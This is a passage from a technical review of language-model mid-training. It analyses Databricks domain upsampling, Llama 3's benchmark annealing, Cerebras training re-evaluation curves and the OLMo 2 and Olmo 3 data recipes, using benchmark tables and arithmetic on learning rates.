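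The model improved more on MMLU than on tests of general knowledge overall. World knowledge, a category of six tests that includes MMLU, rose by 2.4 points. If the tests have equal weight, MMLU accounts for about 1.5 of those points, and the other five tests, which include free-response trivia questions, rose by an average of about 1 point.

Blakeney and colleagues report no repeated runs, so any estimate of the noise in their results has to come from other experiments. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights. The standard deviation between models was 0.57 points on MMLU, 0.41 on GSM8K and 1.11 on HumanEval. Those models were weaker than the Databricks ones and scored at chance on MMLU, so these figures may understate the noise in the Databricks results.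 A test in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) is a closer match. It repeated the last 10% of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training run on three separate samples of the same kind of data, and the MMLU scores were 36.1%, 36.2% and 36.3%.

By these standards, the gains on MMLU and GSM8K are far too large to be due to chance. The HumanEval gain is only about ten problems, which sampling error could produce in a single comparison. But the score also rose at every step from 0% to 30%, so the gain is probably real.

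MMLU scores improved with less of the late mixture than GSM8K scores did. Training on 50 billion tokens of it raised MMLU by 4.5 points, more than half of the largest gain, and the score peaked at 100 billion. GSM8K rose by 2.3 points with 50 billion tokens and kept improving up to 300 billion. MMLU may depend mostly on something a model learns quickly, while GSM8K may benefit from longer practice.

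### Would the late mixture have worked for the whole run?

Blakeney and colleagues recommend using the late mixture for only the last 10% to 20% of training. When they extended it from 20% to 30%, mathematics and code improved but the average score fell, which they read as a trade-off between specialised skills and general ability. They conclude that training on the late mixture for the full trillion tokens would not give a better general model.

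The differences behind this trade-off are small. The average fell by 0.43 points between 20% and 30%, and the most visible decline, 3 points in reading comprehension, only returned that category to roughly its level at 10%. MMLU fell more steadily, but by only 1.4 points in total. There may well be an optimum near 20%, but single runs aren't enough to locate it very precisely.

The conclusion about using the late mixture for a full run goes much further than the data. The longest run used that mixture for 30% of training and still beat the baseline in every row of the table except language understanding. These five points don't show whether the scores would keep falling up to 100%, or whether they would ever fall below the baseline. Data scarcity wouldn't have prevented a full run, which would have repeated the domain-specific datasets about 2.4 times and the code about 1.6 times. Blakeney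 and colleagues accept that another fixed mixture might match their 20% run, but point out that searching for it would take many full training runs.

A useful control would train on the same data as the upsampled run, but in shuffled order, so that only the timing changes. Feng, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) ran this control at Nvidia in *Maximize Your Data's Potential*, using 8-billion-parameter models and 1 trillion tokens. Their early mixture was mostly web text. The late mixture, used for the last 40% of training, raised the share of mathematics from 2.9% to 24% and added a small amount of instruction-like data.

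| Training data | MMLU | GSM8K | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early mixture throughout | 56.25 | 23.43 | 27.61 |
| Both mixtures, shuffled together | 56.49 | 30.86 | 35.55 |
| Early mixture, then late mixture | 56.28 | 40.33 | 38.33 |

On GSM8K, the extra material added about 7 points when it was spread over the whole run, and moving it to the end added another 9.5. (Elsewhere in the paper, Feng and colleagues give 16.60% for a run without the late mixture, which would make the first gain larger but leave the 9.5 points unchanged.) For code, most of the gain came from the material itself rather than its timing. The Databricks gains in mathematics and code probably also come from both the material and its timing, though not necessarily in these proportions.

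Timing can also affect scores on tests of general ability. In *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on one fixed set of educational web pages in different orders, using a quality score for each page. Runs that ended with high-scoring pages did better than runs in random order, while those that only began with such pages did about as well as random order. These experiments support saving good data for the end, but they don't establish how long that final phase should be. Feng and colleagues got their best average with a final phase of 40%, twice the upper limit that Blakeney and colleagues recommend, so the best length evidently depends on the data mixtures.

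The late mixture raised the MMLU score by 7 points at Databricks but not at all at Nvidia, where the model already scored 56% with the early mixture. The Nvidia web text was selected more strictly for quality, so there may have been less knowledge left to gain. Another possible reason is that the Databricks model, at 36%, was still learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. The 13-billion-parameter model that Madaan and colleagues trained from scratch improved suddenly on MMLU at around 800 billion tokens, close to where the Databricks mixtures diverged.

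### Removing the mathematics

To find out which data caused the gains, Blakeney and colleagues repeated the 10% run without the mathematics datasets. They kept each broad category's share the same, so other domain-specific text replaced the mathematics. The first column below shows the model trained on the baseline mixture with half as many tokens.

| Test or category | Baseline, 0.5 trillion | Baseline, 1 trillion | Late mixture with mathematics | Late mixture without mathematics |
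|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 24.70 | 35.69 | 43.19 | 29.71 |
| GSM8K | 10.16 | 14.71 | 20.47 | 11.37 |
| HumanEval | 18.02 | 17.23 | 20.39 | 21.15 |
| World knowledge | 39.29 | 41.77 | 44.72 | 39.08 |
| Common sense | 30.52 | 38.38 | 42.33 | 31.76 |
| Language understanding | 61.47 | 61.52 | 60.41 | 59.97 |
| Symbolic problem solving | 14.10 | 16.28 | 19.55 | 16.80 |
| Reading comprehension | 29.36 | 37.02 | 43.35 | 26.48 |

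Without the mathematics datasets, the late mixture lowered scores on most tests. MMLU ended 6 points below the baseline, and reading comprehension fell from 43.35 to 26.48, more than 10 points below the baseline. Blakeney and colleagues conclude that both the baseline and the upsampled model get most of their mathematical knowledge and reasoning ability from the mathematics datasets.

The fall in GSM8K supports them, but the rest of the pattern is odd for a loss of mathematics. Symbolic problem solving, the category with most of the arithmetic and algebra, fell by less than 3 points and remained slightly above the baseline. Blakeney and colleagues write that every category except programming ended below the baseline, but their own numbers contradict this. The largest fall was in reading comprehension, whose six tests require hardly any calculation because their questions are about the content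 of a passage. That score fell below even that of the model trained on 0.5 trillion tokens. It seems unlikely that 100 billion tokens of code, filtered web pages and specialist text would erase reading ability that took hundreds of billions of tokens to build.

The mathematics datasets may also have contained most of the examples in which a question is followed by its answer. If so, removing them would have made the model worse at answering questions on any subject. This is an inference that nobody can check, because Blakeney and colleagues don't name the datasets, but it is plausible for mathematical web text in general. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), which describes a large mathematics corpus from Nvidia, lists the sites that contribute most to it, with discussion forums and homework-help sites at the top.

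The scores fit this interpretation fairly well. The three categories that fell furthest, reading comprehension, common sense and MMLU, consist mainly of questions. Language understanding hardly moved (60.41 to 59.97), and its four tests ask the model to complete a sentence or passage or work out what a word in it refers to. The rapid early gain on MMLU in the duration test would also make sense if the model was learning the question format rather than facts from 57 subjects.

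There are two reasons to doubt this, however. The prompts for most of the tests already contain solved examples, which should make up for some of the missing practice. The text that replaced the mathematics may also have hurt performance itself. Cloze scores for the same models would help to test the explanation, but Blakeney and colleagues report none.

Contamination could also explain part of the pattern. If the mathematics datasets contained test questions from GSM8K or MMLU, upsampling those datasets would raise the scores and removing them would lower the scores, as happened. Blakeney and colleagues do not describe checking their data for test questions, so contamination remains a possible explanation for the GSM8K results. Leaked mathematics problems could hardly explain the collapse in reading comprehension.

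*Nemotron-CC-Math* gives some support to the view that models gain real knowledge from mathematical text. Its experiments apply the method of Blakeney and colleagues to a stronger model, with 8 billion parameters and 9 trillion tokens of pretraining. Each branch then trained on a mixture with 30% mathematics, and the branches differed only in the mathematics dataset they used. After 300 billion tokens, MMLU scores ranged from 65.20% to 68.20%, and scores on its science and mathematics subjects ranged from 59.20% to 64.26%. Format practice alone would probably have affected all subjects about equally, especially in a model that could already handle the format. The 3-point difference on MMLU is much smaller than the 13.5 points in the removal test, but the two are not directly comparable because every Nvidia branch contained some mathematics.

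Domain upsampling is still in use. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, reports a test of one version in the last 10% of training. But the gains at Databricks are a poor guide to its effect on other models, because Blakeney and colleagues studied a single model size and their baseline solved only 15% of GSM8K. The Nvidia branches solved 71% to 80%, and frontier models now score too close to 100% on GSM8K and HumanEval to gain another 6 or 8 points.

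## Llama 3: a large gain at 8B parameters and almost none at 405B

The Databricks experiments covered a single model size, but in the same year Meta tested two sizes and got very different results for each. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues (2024) describe annealing on the training questions of GSM8K and MATH. By annealing they mean both lowering the learning rate to zero and changing the data mixture. Their 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH. They call the 405-billion-parameter model's improvement negligible and give no figures for it.

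Grattafiori and colleagues don't specify whether these gains are in percentage points or relative, but they are probably in points. Elsewhere they say the 405B model is 2% behind GPT-4o on a multilingual version of MMLU, where the two models scored 83.2 and 85.5. The gap is 2.3 points, or a relative 2.7%, so only the difference in points rounds to 2%. If the gains were relative, a 6.4% gain on a MATH score of 20% would be only 1.3 points.

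Their brief description of the test leaves out the scores before and after, the number of tokens, the learning rate and the share of benchmark questions in the mixture. They measured the gains on "validation sets", which neither benchmark officially has, so they probably used either the test questions or a held-out part of the training questions.

The 8B model probably learned little new mathematics from the anneal. About a quarter of Llama 3's pretraining mixture was mathematical and reasoning text, or nearly 4 trillion tokens over a full run. The GSM8K training set has only about 7,500 problems, which can show the model what kind of solution the test requires but can hardly teach it much more arithmetic.

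### Benchmark data in trials but not in the released models

Meta kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of the annealing data for its released models, although this data did favour high-quality code and mathematics. Grattafiori and colleagues wanted the scores to reflect how well Llama 3 learns from a few examples in the prompt and generalises to unfamiliar tasks. A score doesn't show whether a model has already trained on thousands of problems from the same benchmark. If the 24.0% gain is in percentage points, such training can make a very large difference between two otherwise identical 8B models.

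Meta also used short anneals to judge small, specialised datasets, much as Databricks had done. Grattafiori and colleagues took an 8B model halfway through pretraining and lowered its learning rate linearly to zero over 40 billion tokens. The new dataset made up 30% of this text and the default mixture the other 70%. The alternative was to train several small models on every candidate mixture and extrapolate to a large one, which takes too much compute for a small dataset. (Ai2 later ran small trial anneals as well.)

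Such trials at one model size can overrate data for another. The GSM8K training set would have looked very valuable in a trial on the 8B model, but it did not measurably improve the 405B model.

### What the 405B model had left to gain

Grattafiori and colleagues suggest that the 405B model is strong enough at reasoning and in-context learning (picking up a task from the prompt) that it doesn't need training examples from the benchmark. On this view, both models already have most of the arithmetic ability, but the large model needs only a few solved examples in the prompt to use it, while the small one needs many examples in training. The jump at 8B would then come from easier access to an existing ability, or from familiarity with the format, and would shrink as models get better at using the prompt.

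Two other findings in the same paper fit this view. Meta varied the answer order and prompt format in multiple-choice tests, and the 405B model's scores were especially stable. Its performance seems to depend less on the form of a question, although these tests did not involve worked solutions. Meta also found during post-training that the 8B and 70B models improved significantly when trained on coding data from a stronger model, whereas training the 405B model on its own output didn't help and could make it worse. The 405B model could probably have written most GSM8K solutions itself, so training on them may have helped it just as little.

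Grattafiori and colleagues don't report whether repeated sampling or better prompts would have brought out the same ability in the 8B model before the anneal, so their explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

A ceiling effect could produce the same result, because a model that already solves nearly every problem on a test can't improve much. After post-training, the 405B model scored 91.6% on MGSM, a translated version of GSM8K, and the 8B model scored 68.9%. These scores don't measure the base models directly, but they suggest that the 405B model had less than 10 points left to gain on this kind of problem.

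The ceiling is probably not the whole explanation. Suppose the anneal took the 8B model from 50% to 74%, removing 48% of its errors. The same proportional reduction would take a model from 90% to about 95%, a gain that would be clearly visible with a standard error of 0.8 points on the GSM8K test set. The gain would disappear only if the remaining errors were harder to remove, for example because they came from the most difficult problems or from mistakes in the answer key. The ceiling also doesn't explain the result on MATH, where even the best models of mid-2024 were well short of a perfect score.

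Leaked test questions don't seem to have raised the 405B model's starting score by much. Meta flagged a test question as contaminated if enough of its text consisted of eight-token runs that also occurred in the pretraining data. It flagged 41% of GSM8K and estimated that contamination raised the 405B model's score by 1.3 points and didn't raise the 8B model's. For MATH, it flagged 1% of the questions and found no benefit at either size.

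Repeating the comparison on problems that the 405B model often gets wrong could separate a ceiling effect from Meta's explanation. GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, is a candidate because all the Llama 3 models scored substantially lower on it than on the original.

### Training re-evaluation curves

A third explanation, unrelated to ability, is that the 405B model hardly trained on the benchmark data at all. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), of the chip company Cerebras Systems, argue this in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*. They base their argument on a measurement of how well a finished model retains the text from each part of its training.

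To obtain a training re-evaluation curve, they take the final weights θ_T and compute the loss on every batch the model trained on, in the original order:

L_re(t) = L(Bₜ; θ_T)

where Bₜ is the batch at update t. If the text comes from the same mixture throughout, differences along the curve reflect only when the model saw each batch. The finished model has largely forgotten the earliest batches and predicts them about as well as unseen text. The curve reaches its lowest point later in the run, at the batches the model has retained best. If the learning rate falls to zero, the curve rises again at the very end, because the last batches barely changed the weights.

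Bergsma and colleagues expected good data to help most at the lowest point of the curve. They tested this on models with 610 million parameters, trained on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a mixture rich in code. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, putting the code mixture into a different tenth of the run each time. Under every schedule, placing the code mixture at the lowest point of the curve gave the lowest loss on held-out text of the same kind. Only that position beat spreading the mixture evenly over the whole run.

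The most informative schedule kept the learning rate high after warmup and cut it to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The best position for the good data was before the cut, even though the ordinary training loss fell steeply after it. When the learning rate instead fell linearly to zero, the last tenth of training was the best of the ten positions. That result fits both the new rule and the common practice of saving good data for the end.

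The position of the lowest point follows largely from the optimiser. Llama 3 and most other large language models use AdamW, which makes two changes at each update. It moves the weights by a rescaled gradient uₜ and also shrinks them slightly towards zero, by an amount that depends on a setting λ called weight decay:

θₜ = (1 − ηλ)θₜ₋₁ − ηuₜ.

With α = ηλ and xₜ = −uₜ/λ, this becomes

θₜ = (1 − α)θₜ₋₁ + αxₜ,

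which is the formula for an exponential moving average. The weights are therefore an average of past updates that gives more weight to recent ones and reaches back over roughly 1/(ηλ) updates. Dividing by the total number of updates T gives the averaging timescale as a fraction of the run:

τ = 1/(ηλT).

If τ is 0.1 and the learning rate is constant, an update loses half its weight every 7% of the run. By the end, an update from the middle of the run has less than 1% of the weight of the final update.

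When the learning rate changes during the run, the weight of update i in the final model is

cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ)(1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) … (1 − η_Tλ).

The factor ηᵢλ is small for text that arrives when the learning rate is low, and the product after it is small for text that arrived long ago. A longer timescale preserves older updates, which moves the lowest point of the curve earlier. Because the first factor depends on ηᵢ, learning-rate decay conflicts with data order, the same problem Luo and colleagues studied with sorted web text.

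These weights alone overstate how much of the early text the model retains. An early update was useful for the weights at that time, but the weights have since moved on. Bergsma and colleagues therefore multiply by a power of the training fraction s, which runs from 0 to 1, and predict the shape of the curve as

1 − √c(s) × sᵐ.

They fitted the rule for m on models with 111 million parameters. The predicted curves closely matched the measured ones for models with up to 3.3 billion parameters, with correlations of about 0.98.

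### Two or three updates

For the main part of the 405B run, Meta lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve from 8 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁷. It then lowered the rate linearly to zero over the last 40 million tokens, the figure Grattafiori and colleagues give. A batch held 16 million tokens at that point, so this final phase lasted only two or three updates.

The learning rates of these updates add up to about 10⁻⁶, one-eightieth of the peak learning rate. If the weight decay was 0.1, as in Meta's scaling experiments, the updates contributed about one ten-millionth of the moving average that makes up the final weights. The 40 million tokens were 2.6 millionths of the training text, so each counted about one twenty-fifth as much as an average token. Bergsma and colleagues conclude that the model retained very little from this phase, and that this explains why the benchmark data had no effect.

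The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to the released model's final training phase, which included no benchmark training sets. Meta must have tested the GSM8K and MATH data in a separate run, whose length Grattafiori and colleagues don't report.

| Anneal | Tokens | Learning rate at the start | Updates | Data of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final phase of the released 405B model | 40 million | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 or 3 | High-quality sources, no benchmark training sets |
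| Trials on the half-trained 8B model | 40 billion | About 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, if it followed the same cosine curve | About 2,500, if the batch size was the same | A new dataset, 30% of the mixture |
| Benchmark test at 8B and 405B | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | GSM8K and MATH training sets |

Grattafiori and colleagues refer to the final phase when they introduce annealing, which may be why Bergsma and colleagues assumed that the benchmark test used the same window. The 8B result makes this unlikely, at least for the smaller model. Meta used similar recipes for all sizes, so an 8B model annealed in the same way would also have had only a few updates at a tiny learning rate, and it could not have gained 24 points from them. The explanation works only if Meta tested the 8B model for much longer, or at a much higher learning rate, than the 405B model, which is possible, but there is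 no evidence for it.

The figure of 40 million tokens may also be a misprint for 40 billion, the length of the trials on the 8B model. Meta averaged checkpoints from the final phase, which would make little sense if that phase had only two or three updates. A 40-billion-token phase would have had about 2,500. Even then, the learning rates summed over all the updates would come to only about 0.001 if they started at 8 × 10⁻⁷, compared with around 0.09 when Meta fine-tuned its largest models for about 9,000 updates at 10⁻⁵. A longer 405B test could therefore also have had little effect if it started from the end of the cosine schedule. Bergsma and colleagues may be right about the learning rate even if they are wrong about the number of updates.

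Their own measurements give no reason to expect larger models to retain less. The curves had nearly the same shape at all sizes from 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters when the timescale and training tokens per parameter matched. The dip was deeper when models had trained on fewer tokens per parameter. Llama 3 405B trained on about 39 tokens per parameter and the 8B model on nearly 1,900, so under comparable conditions the 405B model should have retained the benchmark data better.

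An experiment at 3.9 billion parameters supports the general point about very late data. Bergsma and colleagues trained a model on 900 billion tokens, lowering its learning rate to zero, and then trained it on another 18 billion tokens while decaying the learning rate again. They placed 1.3 billion tokens of mathematics-rich text either in the middle of this extra stage or at the end. Placing it in the middle gave a lower loss on held-out mathematical text at all three learning rates, although the effects were small. They did not retrain any of the published recipes they analysed, and the 405B model is about a hundred times larger than any model they measured.

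### Do gains shrink with model size?

The Llama 3 test is weak evidence for a general trend, because Grattafiori and colleagues give no result for their 70B model, and the two models they compare differ in starting score as well as size. The result suggests that training questions from a benchmark add little once a model can solve most of the benchmark's problems. The test involved only two small datasets from one field, so it does not show that mid-training as a whole loses its value.

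Among smaller models, gains often increase with size. In both the LLM-jp and the MiniCPM experiments, the larger model gained more on GSM8K. A very weak model may be unable to learn from worked solutions, and a very strong one may have little left to learn from them, so models in between would gain the most. A model's starting score would then predict its gain better than its number of parameters. To test this, developers could anneal models of several sizes for the same number of updates, with learning rates at the same fraction of their peaks, and evaluate each model on problems that it solves about half the time.

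More recent work doesn't show mid-training gains disappearing in larger models, although it has not repeated Meta's comparison. *Large-Scale Diverse Synthesis for Mid-Training* (2025) compares BoostQA, a synthetic set of questions and answers, with KnowEdu, another mid-training dataset. BoostQA gave better results at every model size in the study, and its lead grew as training went on. It also helped whether mid-training started after 2 trillion or 10 trillion tokens of pretraining.

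The learning-rate decay in annealing may matter even more in large models. *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that the best share of training to spend on the decay was the same across model sizes, but that choosing a worse share hurt larger models more. If this also holds at 405 billion parameters, a badly chosen decay could hide more of the data's value in a large model than in a small one.

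## OLMo 2 and Olmo 3: an open mid-training recipe step by step

Meta published too little about its anneals for anyone else to check the competing explanations. Ai2 releases the weights, training data, code and logs for its OLMo models, along with a checkpoint at least every 1,000 updates. Other researchers can therefore rerun any step between the last pretraining checkpoint and the finished base model, or reuse the data, as Eguchi and colleagues did at LLM-jp. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting whether a model was trained on a given text, also uses the late-stage mixture.

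### Branching, decay and averaging

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the recipe for OLMo 2, which comes in sizes of 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. More than 95% of the pretraining text came from the web. According to Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B*, pretraining used about 4 trillion tokens for the 7B model, 5 trillion for the 13B and 6 trillion for the 32B.

The learning rate followed a cosine curve towards 10% of its peak. For the 7B model, Walsh and colleagues planned the curve for 5 trillion tokens but stopped it at 4 trillion, when the rate was about 19% of the peak. They then lowered the rate linearly to zero over 50 billion tokens of the Dolmino mixture. The 13B run completed its curve before mid-training, and the 32B run stopped slightly short of the end. Most of the decay therefore happened before mid-training, unlike in a warmup-stable-decay run.

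Walsh and colleagues trained the 7B model on Dolmino three times from the same checkpoint, changing only the order of the data, and averaged the resulting weights. For the 13B and 32B models, they averaged four runs each, three on 100 billion tokens and one on 300 billion. Each 7B run added 1.3% to the model's training tokens, and the three together made up 3.7% of the total. The four runs for each larger model used 600 billion tokens, or 11% of the total at 13B and 9% at 32B. The 1B model had a single run of 50 billion tokens.

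The 50-billion-token sample has the make-up already listed for LLM-jp, with about half web text, a fifth mathematics and a sixth FLAN. Web pages had to pass two automatic quality classifiers. From Stack Exchange, Walsh and colleagues kept only questions with an accepted answer and enough votes. They also removed FLAN documents that overlapped by 10% or more with items from their test suite. The mathematics part consists almost entirely of synthetic text:

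| Source | Tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM-MIND | 6.48 billion | Problems in the style of GSM8K with solutions in words |
| Synthetic textbooks | 3.87 billion | Textbook passages that a classifier judged to be mathematical |
| TuluMath | 230 million | Problems and solutions by GPT-4o, which wrote each for a different imagined person |
| MetaMath | 84 million | Public synthetic questions with solutions, filtered |
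| Dolmino SynthMath | 29 million | Plain arithmetic, and GSM8K training problems with changed numbers or new wording |
| GSM8K training set | 2.7 million | The original training problems |
| CodeSearchNet | 1.8 million | Code with descriptions, filtered for mathematics |

Averaging contributed little to the 7B model's jump. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on the successor models, gives scores for the separate runs. On a group of three mathematics tests, the 7B model scored 12.7 before mid-training. Its three runs scored 40.4, 41.4 and 40.8, and the averaged model scored 41.7. The 32B model scored 33.2 before mid-training. Its four runs scored between 51.5 and 51.9, and the averaged model scored 53.9. The 300-billion-token run was one of the two that scored 51.9, so tripling the length brought no visible gain in mathematics.

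Walsh and colleagues also compared averages with the best single run for six candidate mixtures, and concluded that averaging always did at least as well. But in their own results, averaging lowered one mixture's score on a sample of GSM8K questions from 60.5% to 43.0%, far more than sampling error could explain. Averaging only makes sense if the runs end up in the same valley of the loss landscape, and the runs for this mixture may not have done so.

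### The missing run on the old data

Walsh and colleagues trained a branch that continued on the old mixture, which the LLM-jp experiment lacked. They took the 7B checkpoint after 4 trillion tokens and trained it for 50 billion more, once on the pretraining mixture and several times on early versions of the new one. All runs used the same decay of the learning rate to zero. The table below shows the most informative runs. The GSM8K scores are based on only 200 questions, so their standard error is about 3.5 points.

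| Data during the decay | Multiple-choice tests | Tests with free answers | MMLU | GSM8K sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 69.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Pretraining mixture | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Better web text, code and reference works | 75.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Better web text and instruction-like data | 74.2 | 64.1 | 63.0 | 46.0 |
| Better web text and mathematics | 75.7 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |
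| Better web text, mathematics and instruction-like data | 75.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

The learning-rate decay on old data raised the multiple-choice average by 4.4 points, compared with 6.1 for the best mixture. The gains were 2.0 versus 3.3 points on MMLU and 1.3 versus 7.0 on free-answer tests. The decay did not improve GSM8K. These results match the prediction that a decay raises many scores moderately, and they rule it out as the cause of the mathematics jump, at least when the learning rate is already low.

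The fourth row is harder to square with the idea that the model simply learned more mathematics. That mixture contained no mathematical source at all, yet it raised the GSM8K score by 17.5 points. FLAN may include some worked word problems, so the run doesn't isolate the question format. Still, a good part of the jump seems to need only text in which requests are followed by answers. (The mixture with both kinds of data scored 5.5 points below the one with mathematics alone, but that difference is within the error of two samples of 200.)

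Walsh and colleagues also tested whether a higher learning rate in pretraining makes mid-training more effective. It does, but the extra gain only offsets the worse pretraining loss. They trained two 7B models, one with twice the peak learning rate of the other, on 2 trillion tokens and then on 100 billion high-quality ones. The models scored 73.8 and 73.9 on a set of multiple-choice tests. This fits the river-valley picture, in which decaying the learning rate removes the extra loss that comes with a higher rate.

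### Trial anneals: choosing mathematics data cheaply

The early mixtures were weak in mathematics, and testing every new source in a 50-billion-token run would have taken a lot of compute. Walsh and colleagues instead ran 19 small anneals, which they call microanneals. In each, they mixed one or a few sources with web text, usually in about equal parts, and trained the pretrained 7B model on the mix while lowering the learning rate to zero. Together, the microanneals used 130 billion tokens, less than three full runs.

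| Mathematics data | Total tokens | Web text | MMLU | GSM8K sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained checkpoint) | – | – | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Small collection, once | 0.58 billion | 65% | 60.1 | 63.5 |
| Small collection, once, with more web text | 1.72 billion | 88% | 60.9 | 61.0 |
| Small collection, twice | 0.80 billion | 49% | 60.3 | 66.0 |
| Small collection, four times | 1.57 billion | 49% | 60.5 | 65.0 |
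| TinyGSM with solutions as code | 3.17 billion | 48% | 60.4 | 25.0 |
| TinyGSM with solutions in words | 6.40 billion | 52% | 61.4 | 65.5 |
| TinyGSM with solutions in words, twice | 12.6 billion | 51% | 62.1 | 70.0 |

The small collection held about 200 million tokens, including the GSM8K training set and altered copies of it. It raised the score by 35 points in a run of 576 million tokens, which is about 140 updates at the pretraining batch size, or 0.015% of the training so far. The model had already trained on at least 12 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, so it probably didn't learn most of its arithmetic in those 140 updates. More likely, it learned how to use what it already knew. Some of the gain may be new calculation skill, though, because Walsh and colleagues found that plain arithmetic exercises greatly reduced calculation errors in the model's solutions.

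Rewriting made the largest difference. TinyGSM is a public set of about 11 million synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K, with solutions in Python. Walsh and colleagues kept the solutions that ran and consisted only of variable assignments, then wrote the computed value next to each line. Training on this version slightly lowered the GSM8K score. They then had the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct turn the annotated code into worked solutions in ordinary language, and training on those raised the score to 65.5%. The two versions contain the same problems and calculations, although the run on the rewritten version was twice as long. GSM8K prompts show solved examples in words, so practice with code evidently didn't carry over to them.

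The evidence on repetition is weaker than Walsh and colleagues suggest. They recommend repeating scarce data a few times, but the scores of 63.5, 66.0 and 65.0 for one, two and four passes are too close to tell apart on a 200-question test. The rise from 65.5 to 70.0 with a second pass over TinyGSM is more encouraging, but it could also be noise. A few repeats did no visible harm in these runs. The share of mathematics also seemed to matter little, since the same collection worked about as well when web text made up 88% of the mixture.

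The published comparison of filtering thresholds comes from the longer runs on web text. A strict threshold on the second quality classifier kept 5.8% of the documents, and a looser one kept 20.3%. The looser filter did better, with 75.2 against 73.5 on multiple-choice tests and 63.1 against 62.4 on MMLU. This suggests that stricter filtering isn't always better, but a single pair of runs isn't enough to identify the best threshold.

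### Gains on tests that played no part in the recipe

Choosing data by its effect on 200 GSM8K questions favours data that looks like GSM8K. To check whether their recipe had become too specialised, Walsh and colleagues held out three benchmarks and most of GSM8K's questions during development. The table gives scores before and after mid-training.

| Test | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
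| *Used in development* | | | | |
| MMLU | 26.9 → 44.3 | 59.8 → 63.7 | 63.4 → 67.5 | 72.9 → 74.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 26.1 → 51.3 | 72.6 → 79.8 | 80.2 → 83.5 | 88.7 → 90.4 |
| HellaSwag | 67.5 → 69.5 | 81.3 → 83.8 | 84.8 → 86.4 | 84.2 → 89.7 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 67.8 → 66.5 | 75.8 → 77.2 | 79.4 → 81.5 | 82.4 → 83.0 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 16.1 → 20.8 | 29.0 → 36.9 | 34.6 → 46.7 | 40.6 → 50.2 |
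| DROP (reading with some calculation) | 25.1 → 34.0 | 40.7 → 60.8 | 49.6 → 70.7 | 57.2 → 74.3 |
| *Held out* | | | | |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 24.5 → 36.3 | 44.6 → 50.4 | 48.2 → 54.2 | 56.8 → 61.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 11.1 → 16.1 | 27.4 → 31.0 | 31.2 → 35.1 | 38.5 → 43.3 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 50.1 → 54.7 | 74.6 → 78.0 | 80.3 → 81.9 | 85.4 → 88.0 |
| *Partly held out* | | | | |
| GSM8K | 3.3 → 43.8 | 24.1 → 67.5 | 37.3 → 75.1 | 56.2 → 78.8 |

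Walsh and colleagues had planned to hold out GSM8K, but when they noticed how weak the models were in mathematics, they set aside 200 of its 1,319 questions for development. The final scores come from the other 1,119. Although the developers hadn't used those questions, the task was already familiar because most of the mathematics data imitates GSM8K.

The other three held-out tests gained an average of 4.3 points at 7B, 3.8 at 13B and 3.9 at 32B. The six development tests, which shaped the recipe, gained 7.2, 7.4 and 6.1, but DROP accounts for nearly all of the difference. Without it, the development tests gained 4.6, 4.6 and 3.9 points, about the same as the held-out ones. DROP may be a special case because OLMo 2's FLAN data probably included many DROP training examples. When Ettinger and colleagues later cleaned the data for Olmo 3, which reuses the same part of FLAN, they removed more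 than 60,000 DROP training examples from FLAN and similar sources.

So only a small part of the gain is general. Held-out scores rose by about 4 points in the three larger models, while GSM8K rose by between 23 and 43. Some of those 4 points must come from lowering the learning rate, because doing so on the old data added 2.0 points to MMLU by itself. The held-out tests are also fairly similar to the development tests. MMLU-Pro and AGIEval use multiple-choice questions much like MMLU's, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge, as Natural Questions does.

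(The 1B model is an exception. It scored close to chance on MMLU and ARC-Challenge even after 4 trillion tokens, then rose by 17 and 25 points. It had probably not yet learned to answer with a letter.)

The jump in mathematics extends beyond GSM8K. Ettinger and colleagues found that the OLMo 2 checkpoints' MATH scores rose from 5.6% to 19.1% at 7B and from 13.6% to 31.0% at 32B. Their group of three mathematics tests also includes GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. The 7B model finished at 38.8% on that test, up from about 8%, a starting score inferred from the group average. Memorised answers can't explain this rise because the problems use new numbers. On code, the same model's score rose only from 7.1 to 10.4.

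### What changed in Olmo 3

OLMo 2's late mixture had one main target. Ettinger and colleagues also wanted Olmo 3, released at the end of 2025 in 7B and 32B sizes, to improve on code and factual questions and to be a better base for training a reasoning model. Mid-training again followed pretraining, which used 5.5 to 5.9 trillion tokens, and added 100 billion more, less than 2% of the total. They mid-trained the 32B model twice and averaged the weights of the two resulting models, which raised the score on the mathematics benchmarks from 66.8 and 65.4 to 69.7. Averaging brought no similar gain at 7B, so that model comes from a single run.

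| Type | Share | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.5% | The best pages from pretraining, and a new crawl of scientific and educational sites |
| Code | 20.0% | Filtered GitHub code, half of it with a gap to fill, and rewritten Python programs |
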